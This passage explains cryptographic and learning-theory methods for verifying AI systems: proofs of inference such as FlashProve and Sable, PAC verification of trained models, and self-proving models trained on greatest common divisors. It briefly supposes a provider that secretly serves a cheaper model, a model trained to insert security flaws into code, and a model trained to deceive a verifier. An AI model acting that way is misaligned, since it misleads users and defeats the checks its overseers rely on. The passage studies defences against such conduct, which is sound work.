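The verifier's first question in this protocol is a random point at which to compare the claimed output with the true one. The attackers wrote a program that calculates this point while it runs. The program computes the commitment to its private input, hashes the commitment as the Fiat-Shamir method will, and then chooses an output that agrees with the false claim at that point. Suppose the prover wants to claim two outputs of 0 and the point is 5, modulo 97. The program outputs 5 and 4, which are the values of the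 line 5 − X at X = 0 and X = 1. At X = 5 this line has the value 0, as the claimed outputs would give. The false claim therefore survives the first question, and the prover can answer the remaining questions truthfully.

The attack needs a specially written program, so one defence is for users to accept proofs only about programs they have inspected. Inspectors have to read the code rather than just test its outputs, because Khovratovich and his colleagues also showed how to rewrite any program so that it still gives the right output for every input, yet they can prove that it gives any output they like. A technical defence is to make the hash require more computation than the program can do. Arnon and Yogev (2025) developed this into a modified Fiat-Shamir method with a new kind of proof of work, and proved that it stops attacks of this family in an idealised model.

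The soundness of the version without a private input is better established. Jawale, Kalai, Khurana and Zhang proved in 2021 that suitable hash functions keep it sound when the Fiat-Shamir method is applied, under a strong form of a standard assumption about lattice problems. Proofs about language models, however, usually involve a private input that includes the model's weights. The 2025 attack does not transfer directly to these proofs, because a fixed, public model architecture does not contain the self-predicting code that the attack needs. This does not prove that such systems are sound.

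### Proving which model wrote a reply

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it scores every candidate and picks either the one with the highest score (greedy decoding) or one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model sees only the text that comes back. Solberg points out that the customer cannot tell whether the provider used a cheaper model, compressed the weights or cut the answer short.

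Proofs of inference (running a trained model) address this problem. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, typically the root of a Merkle tree. For each request, it proves that the committed weights, applied to the customer's prompt, produce the reply. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without needing the weights or a graphics processor.

In Sable, the proof works backwards from the reply, one layer of the model at a time. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. Sum-check reduces a claim about the product of two matrices to claims about each matrix at random points. The verifier checks claims about weights against the commitment and traces claims about intermediate results to the layer below, until it reaches the prompt, which it knows.

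Other steps, such as exponentials, do not fit easily into a polynomial. Sable takes their values from a public table, and the prover shows that every value it used is in the table. If the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 3, then

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

The left side lists the lookups and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. A lookup of 7 would add 1/(Z − 7) to the left side. No entry on the right could match that term, so a test at a random Z would almost certainly expose it.

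This test has a loophole because the calculations are modulo a prime. If the prime were 97, a prover that looked up the forbidden 7 exactly 97 times would add 97/(Z − 7), which is 0 modulo 97. The number of lookups must therefore stay below the prime. Sable's prime is about two billion, but a text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, so Solberg divides them into groups of about a billion and tests each group separately. The sums in the other calculations must also stay below the prime, as in sum-check.

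### FlashProve

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a system of this kind called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes it as a prototype developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token uses only part of the network, in this case about 17 billion weights.

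Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes. A single H100 graphics processor then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Help Net Security reports that the process takes about 72 times the ordinary graphics-processor time across all runs, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Earlier systems were far slower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's report says that a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

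Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared FlashProve with the time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, takes to process a prompt. A server can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which is usually much faster than writing a reply one token at a time. FlashProve's overhead relative to generation time could therefore be lower for a long reply.

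In the main benchmark, FlashProve also proved only one generated token per request. Solberg explains that its default policy checks whether this token is the highest-scoring continuation of the text before it. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. According to Ticong, Anthropic measured no difference in speed between the two policies.

### A slower system that proves more

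Solberg's Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, is designed differently. It proves the whole reply, including that the model stopped where it should have. Without that second part, a provider could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof of the shorter text. Sable also covers randomly sampled replies. The customer contributes a random number that helps determine the sampling, so the provider cannot try many replies and keep the one it prefers, although it could refuse to answer until it gets a number it likes.

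| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one graphics processor | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Checking time on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
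| Proving time relative to ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The relative overheads in the table are not directly comparable. Solberg measured Sable against his own model-running software, which takes 2.7 times as long to process prompts as a common alternative.

The last row matters most to companies that keep their weights secret. Each Sable proof reveals the encoded weights at a few random positions, and anyone who collects any half of the encoded values in a block can calculate the rest. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the entire model. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

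FlashProve prevents such leaks by including extra randomness in its commitment. This randomness eventually runs out, and the provider then has to make a new commitment. Solberg gives a limit of 688,127 batches. At 24 requests each, that is about 16.5 million requests, close to the 16 million that Help Net Security reports. But FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

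For small models, the proofs are already much easier to check. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds for whole replies from GPT-2 and Gemma 3, although proofs are generated at only 174 and 86 tokens per minute.

### The proven model is not quite the served one

Graphics processors normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server processes together, so the same model can give slightly different scores for the same prompt. If the difference changes one token, all the later tokens may change too.

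A proof needs exact numbers, so FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that calculates in integers. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit floating-point model produce different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable with Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is 13.7%.

These small rates add up over a reply. If each token independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one reply in a thousand would match on all of its first 100 tokens. Anthropic compared 192 stored replies from floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, and according to Ticong, none matched at every position. An exact check would have rejected every reply, even though the provider had done nothing wrong.

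A provider can therefore either use the looser policy, which gives a dishonest provider some room to choose among high-scoring tokens, or serve the integer model itself, with somewhat lower quality. In Sable's tests on two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the 16-bit models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B generates text for a single user slightly faster than a version with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but for 32 users at once it reaches only 79% of the floating-point version's speed.

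### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof, to establish FlashProve's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge property. Help Net Security explains that the team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, but nobody has formally proved that they always will.

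Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match. A person still has to check that the formal statements express the intended guarantees. The prover has not been formally verified. A mistake in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could reveal the weights or make honest proofs fail. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which applies 28 Lean modules to a related system, also lists as unfinished the formal link between its mathematical description and the code that builds its circuits.

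Two incidents from 2026 show that such gaps are dangerous. In April, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had exploited flaws in Google's prover code to produce a proof of a better quantum circuit than Google's, without any scientific advance. In June, Axiom reported that a flaw in a verifier used on the Starknet blockchain had allowed it to forge proofs of false statements. The flaws in both systems have since been fixed. Neither attack required breaking the hash function.

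### Cheaper checks

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster proving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to the intermediate results in a Merkle tree and opens only those on randomly chosen paths through the network. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The protocol resembles Kilian's but lacks the encoding that spreads errors, so a provider that tampers with only a few values is more likely to escape detection.

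Another approach, *TOPLOC*, stores a 258-byte summary of intermediate results for every 32 tokens and tolerates small floating-point differences. The verifier needs its own copy of the model to check the summary.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, return to secret questions. The customer hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and knows in advance what scores the right model gives for them. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing their positions. In the small models the researchers tried, floating-point noise changed the scores by a total of at most 10.9, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471, so the test could tell the two apart. But a provider that skips one random token of the same prompt would escape detection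 97% of the time, and the method works only if the provider can run the model on encrypted text, which itself takes a lot of computation.

### A valid proof of a wrong answer

A proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights produced a given reply from a given text. The proof is equally valid whether the model gives the right or wrong date for a battle. If someone trained the model to insert security flaws into code, the proof confirms only that this model wrote the code.

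Even identifying the model depends on where the commitment comes from. Solberg stresses that customers must not accept it from the server that produces the proof, since a dishonest server could commit to any model. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. The customer also has to see the full text that the model received, because the provider could change the reply by adding instructions to the prompt, without changing the model.

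The proofs are still valuable to auditors, who often test a model without knowing whether customers will get the same one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, gives this as a reason for proving which version of a model is running. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined many proofs of inference into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on a public test. If the provider later proves its replies against the same commitment to those weights, customers know they are getting the model that achieved the score. The certificate covers only the model's answers to the test questions, so whether the model behaves as well on others remains a matter of judgement.

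## Can a buyer check a trained model with less data than training takes?

A proof of inference can show a customer which model scored 80% on a test, but not whether 80% is a good score. In the MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who claims to have collected good data and trained a good model. The model costs $1,000,000 and is right on 80% of a validation set. That may be the best anyone can do if the labels are mostly noise, but a cheap rule might reach 99% if they are easy to predict.

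*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) treats the seller as the prover and the buyer as the verifier. The seller claims that the model is close to the best of its kind. The buyer has some labelled examples, but too few to train a model. A proof that the seller ran the training program correctly would not establish the seller's claim, because the seller may have used skewed data or the program may have stopped at a poor solution.

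### What the seller has to prove

Suppose each example is a pair (x, y), where x describes a patient and the label y is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The examples come from an unknown distribution D. A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts y from x, and its loss L_D(h) is the probability that h(x) differs from y. A hypothesis class H is a set of such rules, and L_D(H) is the lowest loss of any rule in H.

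An algorithm PAC learns H ("probably approximately correct") if, for every distribution D and all positive ε and δ, it finds with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h with

L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε.

For a fixed δ, the number of labelled examples this takes is proportional to d/ε². Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For example, cut-off rules, which predict 1 above some score and 0 below it, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single input either label, but they cannot label a lower-scoring input 1 and a higher-scoring input 0.

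PAC verification has the same goal, but a prover helps. A class is PAC verifiable if a verifier and an honest prover, both running in polynomial time, meet two conditions for all D, ε and δ:

- **Completeness.** With the honest prover, the verifier outputs a hypothesis that satisfies the inequality with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness.** With any prover, however powerful, the verifier outputs a hypothesis that violates the inequality with probability at most δ.

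The left side of the inequality, the model's loss, is easy to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,050 random examples are enough to estimate it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the model is. If the buyer knew that some rule in the class made no errors, this estimate would be enough, because the right side would be just ε.

A buyer who doesn't know how well the best rule in the class does can't tell whether a model with a loss of 15% is excellent or very poor for that class. The seller must therefore prove that no rule in the class does much better. To check this without the seller's help, the buyer would need to estimate the losses of all the rules at once, which takes about as many examples as learning does.

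### Proving that no rule does well

For some classes, one message from the prover is enough. Consider cut-off rules for a medical test with scores between 0 and 1. The prover claims that 20% of all patients are ill but score below 0.4, and that another 20% are healthy but score above 0.6. If this is true, every cut-off rule has a loss of at least 20%. A rule with a cut-off below 0.4 predicts illness for everyone above 0.6, so it is wrong about the healthy patients in the second group. A rule with a higher cut-off predicts health for everyone below 0.4, so it is wrong about the ill patients in the first group.

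Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of groups a certificate of loss. The verifier only has to check the two percentages on its own examples. But the certificate may understate the loss. If the best rule has loss ℓ, a certificate for ℓ/2 always exists, but a certificate for more may not. So when given a certificate for 20%, the verifier has to accept models with losses of up to about 40%. It learns that the model errs at most about twice as often as the best rule.

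Learning a single cut-off takes no more data than checking the certificate, so the prover saves the verifier no data. The prover does save data when there are d separate cut-offs, for example one for each of d clinics. The certificate then lists 2d groups and their percentages. Estimating every percentage separately would take at least about d examples, but the verifier only needs to test whether the whole list fits the data, which takes about √d examples.

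The simplest such test counts coincidences, which are pairs of examples from the same group. Suppose a prover claims that a million groups are all equally common. If that is true, a verifier that draws 10,000 examples, which form about 50 million pairs, should find about 50 coincidences. If the examples came from only half of the groups, it would find about 100. The verifier can tell these cases apart even though it has never seen most of the groups.

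In the full protocol, the verifier needs on the order of √d · log d · log(1/δ)/ε⁶ examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the saving comes from the prover and not from the looser goal, since without a prover, even getting within a factor of two of the best loss takes at least about d/log d examples. But the honest prover needs roughly d³ examples, far more than learning takes, because it has to supply extremely accurate percentages.

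The ε⁶ also affects whether verification takes less data than learning. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the verifier needs a million times √d examples, while a learner needs 100 times d, so the verifier needs fewer examples only if d exceeds 100 million. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that a better test would reduce ε⁶ to ε².

### Getting the benefit of queries without making any

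In the second protocol, the verifier uses data that is easier to get than the prover's. The prover can choose any input and ask for its label, which learning theorists call a membership query, while the verifier sees only random examples.

Each input is now a string of n bits, with all strings equally likely, and a fixed function f determines the labels. The parity of a set of positions is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise. If we write the labels 0 and 1 as 1 and −1, every function of n bits is a weighted sum of the 2^n parities. A parity's weight in the sum for f, called its Fourier coefficient, measures how well the parity agrees with f. A weight of 0.1 means they agree on 55% of inputs. A function is Fourier-sparse if only a few of its weights are nonzero.

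The verifier can estimate any single weight by counting agreements in its random examples, but a function of 100 bits has about 10^30 weights, too many to estimate one by one. A learner that can choose its inputs can find the large weights by flipping bits. Suppose f is the parity of positions 1 and 3, so f(1011) = 0. Flipping the first bit gives f(0011) = 1, so position 1 matters. Flipping the second bit instead gives f(1111) = 0, so position 2 does not matter.

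Random examples of 100 bits almost never include two strings that differ in only one position. If f agrees with a parity on only 55% of inputs, nobody knows a fast way to find that parity from random examples, and cryptographers widely assume that none exists. This assumption is called learning parity with noise. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm uses queries to quickly find every parity whose weight is at least a chosen threshold τ.

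Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier run this algorithm on labels that the prover supplies. One round works as follows:

1. The verifier takes m random labelled examples, picks a position i* at random and flips that bit in all m strings. It then considers all the strings that it can make by adding flipped strings together, bit by bit modulo 2. It sends the prover a random basis of this set, which is a short list of strings that generates the rest.
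2. The prover takes every string in the set, flips each of its n positions in turn, and sends the label of each resulting string.
3. Flipping position i* a second time restores the verifier's original strings, so the prover has labelled these too. The verifier compares their labels with the ones it already has and rejects if any differ.
4. The verifier tries every possible list of values that a parity could take on the basis strings. The right list determines the parity's value on the whole set. Comparing this value with the prover's label after a flip at position i indicates whether i belongs to the parity. Since some labels mislead, the verifier takes a majority vote for each position.

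After many rounds, the verifier has a list of candidate parities. It estimates their weights from its own random examples and outputs the weighted sum. Useless parities on the list do no harm, because their estimated weights will be close to zero. To cheat, the prover must hide an important parity, which requires sending false labels.

But the prover does not know which labels the verifier can check. A random string is still random after one bit has changed, so the prover cannot learn i* from the set, and the random basis keeps it from learning which strings came from the verifier's examples. Suppose that for some position, more than a fraction τ/4 of the labels are false. The verifier picks that position with probability 1/n and then finds a false label with probability at least τ/4. If at most a fraction τ/4 of the labels are false for every position, the majority votes in a round still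 find any given large parity with high probability.

For n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the paper's formulas require 26 labelled examples and about 6.7 billion labels from the prover in each round. Each round gives the verifier at least a 1 in 4,000 chance of catching a prover that lies too much. To bring the error down to 1%, the verifier needs about 27,000 rounds and 690,000 random examples. All the rounds can run at once, so two messages are enough, but the prover has to supply more than 10^14 labels, which is polynomial but hardly practical.

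The verifier in this protocol gets random examples from a trusted source and never chooses which inputs that source labels. By questioning the prover, it still obtains a result that a fast learner is believed to need such queries to reach. The prover's help saves computing time, since a verifier with unlimited time could find the answer itself by comparing every parity with its random examples.

A simpler protocol suits cases where unlabelled inputs are easy to get but labels are not. The verifier sends the prover many inputs, receives their labels, checks some of them against labels it obtained itself, and trains a model on the rest. As before, it hides which labels it can check. If the prover mislabels 1% of inputs and cannot predict which ones the verifier will check, the verifier catches it with probability 99% by checking 459 labels, regardless of d. The verifier needs to obtain fewer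 labels itself, but it still has to train the model.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, greatly reduced the number of random examples the verifier needs. In their version of the parity protocol, the verifier can find a parity whose weight is within a small constant of the largest using a number of examples that doesn't depend on n. A second protocol verifies functions that depend on only k of the n bits, with about 2^k examples. A third covers AC⁰[2], the functions that small circuits of constant depth can compute with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. There the verifier gets within a factor polynomial in log n of the best loss, and both parties need slightly more than polynomial time.

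### A class where the prover is little help

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of functions for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning. There are 2d² possible inputs, and the correct label is always 1. Each function labels half of the inputs 1 and the rest 0, and any two functions share at most three quarters of their 1s. If the data are drawn uniformly from the inputs that one function labels 1, that function is always right, and every other function errs at least a quarter of the time.

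For d = 1,000 there are two million inputs, so a verifier with 500 examples will probably not see any input twice. Its examples then look the same whether the data cover all the inputs or only one half. If the data cover all the inputs, every function in the class has a loss of 1/2, and the verifier must accept whichever one an honest prover proposes. A dishonest prover can behave the same way when the data cover only one half, and the verifier will probably accept a bad function.

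The verifier needs a number of examples proportional to d, while learning takes about d log d. This holds only if the verifier must output a function from the class. Otherwise the prover could propose the rule "always 1", and the verifier could confirm it with a few examples.

### How much can a prover save?

Shafer's lecture presents a 2023 result by him and Saachi Mutreja that the verifier needs at least about √d/ε² examples for every class with VC dimension d. The bound again comes from the need to see repeated inputs. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and the class can label them in every possible way. A verifier with 100 examples will almost certainly see no input twice, so it cannot tell whether the labels come from separate coin tosses or from a fixed function. If they come from coin tosses, every rule has a loss of 1/2, and the verifier has to accept one. If they come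 from a fixed function, the best rule makes no errors, but a prover that acts as if the labels were coin tosses can make the verifier accept a rule with a loss near 1/2.

Learning takes about d/ε² examples. In his doctoral thesis, *Topics in the Theory of Learning*, Shafer (2023) concludes that verification can reduce this number quadratically in some natural cases, but never by more. For a class with d = 1,000,000, a prover could reduce the number of examples by a factor of up to about 1,000.

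Mutreja and Shafer also came close to this limit for rules that predict 1 inside a union of intervals and 0 elsewhere. The prover sends a simplified description of the whole data distribution, and the verifier tests whether its own examples fit that description. This method takes about √d/ε^2.5 examples and avoids the factor of two in the certificates. With ε = 0.1, and again ignoring constants, verification now takes fewer examples than learning once d exceeds 10.

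Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reached the optimal √k/ε² examples for unions of k intervals. Their verifier tests only whether the prover's description gives the right error rates for the rules in the class, even if it is wrong in other respects. The verifier can then find the best loss from the description without further examples. The method also works for unions of k separate rectangles in any fixed number of dimensions, but the number of examples then grows as k^(6/7), multiplied by powers of log k and 1/ε. For ten million rectangles, k^(6/7) is only ten times smaller than k, and the other factors could easily cancel the saving.

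The quadratic limit applies to verifiers that must work for every distribution, including those with random labels. If a fixed function determines the labels, a prover that knows the function can send it to the verifier, which can check it using a number of examples that does not depend on d. Gur and colleagues prove that if the honest prover may use unlimited computation, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of Boolean functions. They conclude that the verification model becomes trivial in this case. The difficult part is designing protocols that a real seller could carry out.

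### What the buyer still has to supply

These results are theorems about cut-offs, intervals, parities and small circuits, and none gives a protocol for a large neural network, let alone a language model. A lower bound by Bun and colleagues suggests how the number of examples the verifier needs might grow for richer classes. If the rules in a class can fit random labels on m examples noticeably better than chance, the verifier needs at least about √m examples. This holds even if the honest prover only has to succeed when the inputs follow one known distribution, as long as soundness holds for all distributions. For m = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1,000 examples, up to a constant, but no known protocol achieves that bound for such classes in general.

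The buyer also needs examples from the distribution on which the model will be used. A hospital that checks a model on last year's patients has no guarantee for next year's if the patient population changes. Even the best rule in a poor class may be a bad rule, so a seller who chooses the class could prove truthfully that a weak model is nearly the best in that class.

In the April 2020 version of their paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use, in which developers might prove that an AI design fits human wishes before switching it on, without specifying those wishes formally. The September revision leaves this out and instead discusses scientific studies, which other researchers might check with less new data than a full replication needs. The verifier could apply PAC verification to human wishes only if it had trustworthy labels expressing them, for situations like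 those in which the system will be used.

Even with such labels, the guarantee covers only the average loss. With ε = 0.01, the buyer may accept a model that is wrong about every patient with a certain rare disease if those patients make up less than 1% of the distribution. The buyer also does not learn whether any particular answer is correct.

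## Can a model prove that its own answer is correct?

A language model that answers 90% of algebra questions correctly may still be wrong about the one a student asks. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student called Bob who receives the answer 42 and wonders whether to believe it. The 90% is an average over many questions, so Bob can't use it to determine whether this particular answer is correct. Gozon and Tian compare this problem to that of a patient facing a medical procedure that kills one in 100, who wants to know whether she will be the one who dies. Bob could ask the model to explain its answer, but a model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer and can fail to justify a right one.

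Amit and colleagues propose training a model to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that this particular answer is correct. They call such a model self-proving. The verifier is an ordinary program that someone writes by hand for one kind of task, and a person proves mathematically that it is sound.

### What the definition promises

Let F(x) be the correct output for an input x. The model sends an output y, and the verifier V questions the model to check whether y = F(x). As in any interactive proof, V must be complete and sound for every x. Here an honest prover always succeeds, and s is the soundness error.

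The definition of a self-proving model adds a third condition, this time on the model. Let μ be the distribution of inputs that users are expected to send. The model is β-self-proving for V and μ if

Pr[V accepts y after questioning the model] ≥ β,

where x comes from μ and y is the model's own output. The same model produces y and replies to the questions.

Soundness holds for every question and every model, including one trained to deceive. The figure β is only an average over μ for one model. If users begin to ask harder questions than those in μ, the model may fail to prove a larger share of its answers, but the verifier still accepts each wrong answer with probability at most s. The hospital in the previous section had no such protection when its patients changed.

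A self-proving model must also be accurate. If the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least β, and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, then the model is right with probability at least β − s. For example, if β is 96% and s is 1%, the model answers at least 95% of questions correctly.

An accurate model may be unable to prove any of its answers, so a rejection does not show that the answer was wrong. Amit and colleagues suggest that the user then ask for a new answer or find a better model. If s is not zero, each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted. With s = 1%, a model that is always wrong has up to an 18% chance of getting an answer accepted within 20 attempts.

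The definition also has a version for answers that need only be close, though someone still has to define "close" as a formula. For example, if a model has to count the primes up to some number below a billion and the user tolerates an error of 100, the verifier has to reject only answers that are off by more than 100.

### A proof about 212 and 159

For their experiments, Amit and colleagues chose the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 the model should answer 53. As proof it sends two whole numbers, known as Bézout coefficients, which here are 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

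- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
- The coefficients produce the answer, since 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so cannot exceed it.

The same argument works for every pair of numbers, so a wrong answer never passes. If the model answers 51, the first check fails, because 212 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 51. If it answers 1, the first check succeeds, but the second fails whatever coefficients the model sends, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and so cannot equal 1.

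The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier needs no random coins and asks no questions. The coefficients are a written proof of the kind that defines NP, and the prover can send them in one message. Checking them takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. Computing the answer takes only a little longer, because Euclid's algorithm quickly finds both the divisor and the coefficients. The task is useful for testing whether a model can learn to prove that its answers are correct, though nobody needs a language model to do it.

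### Learning from accepted transcripts

The first training method, transcript learning, needs records of conversations in which the verifier accepted the answer. To collect them, the trainer has an honest prover talk to the verifier about many inputs drawn from μ. The model then learns to predict the answer and the prover's replies in each record, one token at a time, as language models learn to predict text. It doesn't learn to predict the questions, because the verifier will supply those.

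Efficiency is the reason to train a prover when an honest one already exists, according to *Lecture 13* (Zhao and Kang, 2026), notes of an MIT lecture by Orr Paradise, one of the paper's authors. The honest prover has to handle every input, even the hardest, whereas the model needs to handle only the inputs that people usually send. The model may therefore take less computation to run, not counting its training.

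When no fast honest prover is available, the trainer can sometimes start with a solution and build the problem from it. Suppose the model should take a prime p and return the prime factors of p − 1, which some cryptographic systems require. Finding these factors is generally hard when p has hundreds of digits, but the trainer can pick the factors first, multiply them and add 1. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 is 43, which is prime, so 43 becomes the problem and 2, 3 and 7 the solution. If the result is not prime, the trainer picks other factors. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns specific to how its training problems were generated and do worse on problems from elsewhere.

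To analyse the method, they consider the probability A that the model's messages match the honest prover's exactly when the verifier asks both the same questions. The verifier accepts every matching conversation and perhaps some others, so A is never higher than the model's true rate of acceptance. Each training step moves the parameters, on average, in the direction that increases A fastest. Under certain assumptions, the number of transcripts that suffices for an expected acceptance rate of at least 1 − ε is

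N = 4(C · B · L / ε)².

Here C is the largest number of tokens that the prover sends, B bounds the size of the parameters of some nearly perfect model, and L bounds how sharply the model's predictions change with its parameters. Doubling C quadruples N, so designers of proof systems for models have a reason to keep messages short. The theorem assumes that A is a concave function of the parameters, so training cannot get stuck on a local peak. That assumption is generally false for neural networks, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula cannot predict how much data a real training run will need.

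### Learning from the verifier's decision

The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), needs no honest prover and no stored transcripts. The model answers an input from μ and replies to the verifier's questions. The trainer runs the verifier's code and discards the conversation if the verifier rejects. If the verifier accepts, the trainer adjusts the parameters to make every token the model wrote more likely. Amit and colleagues prove that the average adjustment points in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, but they don't prove how long training takes.

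RLVF works only if the model already convinces the verifier sometimes. The verifier returns a single bit at the end of the conversation, which doesn't show which message went wrong. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the trainer has to generate a million conversations, on average, for each useful one. Zhao and Kang report that people therefore usually start with some transcript learning and then switch to RLVF.

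### What a small model learned to prove

Amit and colleagues trained a GPT-style network from scratch. It had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The inputs were pairs of numbers between 1 and 10,000, drawn so that a number between 1 and 10 was about as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. The main transcript-learning runs took 100,000 training steps on about 10 million examples, so each example appeared roughly ten times. The test used 1,000 new pairs.

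| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with annotated steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Of 1,000 answers from the model in the second row, about 988 would be right, but the verifier would accept only 603. It would reject the other 385 right answers along with the 12 wrong ones. Learning to prove their answers also lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point.

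One reason for the gap is that answers are easier to guess than proofs. About two thirds of the pairs in this distribution have no common factor except 1, so a model that always answered 1 would be right that often. The coefficients vary much more. For example, for 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, the honest prover sends −11 and 13.

The annotated transcripts show how to get there. Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and keeps track of how each remainder arises from the original numbers:

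| Division | Remainder in terms of 46 and 39 |
|---|---|
| 46 = 1 × 39 + 7 | 7 = 46 − 39 |
| 39 = 5 × 7 + 4 | 4 = −5 × 46 + 6 × 39 |
| 7 = 1 × 4 + 3 | 3 = 6 × 46 − 7 × 39 |
| 4 = 1 × 3 + 1 | 1 = −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 |

The trainer put the first steps of this calculation, up to a fixed number T, before the coefficients. In use, the model writes these steps too, but a simple program removes them and sends the verifier only the coefficients. The verifier stays as short and as sound as before because it never relies on the steps.

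Models trained with more annotated steps proved more of their answers. Every model also proved more answers than it could have by only copying the annotated steps. Copying would work only for pairs that Euclid's algorithm finishes within T steps, and Amit and colleagues estimated the share of such pairs for each T to make the comparison. The models had evidently learned something beyond the annotated steps, though the experiment does not show what.

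The base used to write the numbers made a smaller difference. The main experiments used base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, because François Charton had found that networks learn common divisors more easily in a base with many prime factors. Across 68 bases, those with more prime factors also led to more proofs, but only by a few percentage points.

RLVF was much slower than transcript learning. It took four million training steps and ran for a month and four days on one graphics processor, while an annotated run took about 75 minutes. The final rate is 78.3% in the paper's table and 79.3% in its text, a difference smaller than the sampling error of a test on 1,000 pairs. The starting rate is 40% in one place and 48% in another. Either way, the model improved a great deal without seeing any more honest proofs.

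These results show that a small network can learn to write valid proofs for one simple task. They do not test whether a model can learn to convince a verifier that asks questions, because this verifier asks none.

### Rewards from checkers that may be wrong

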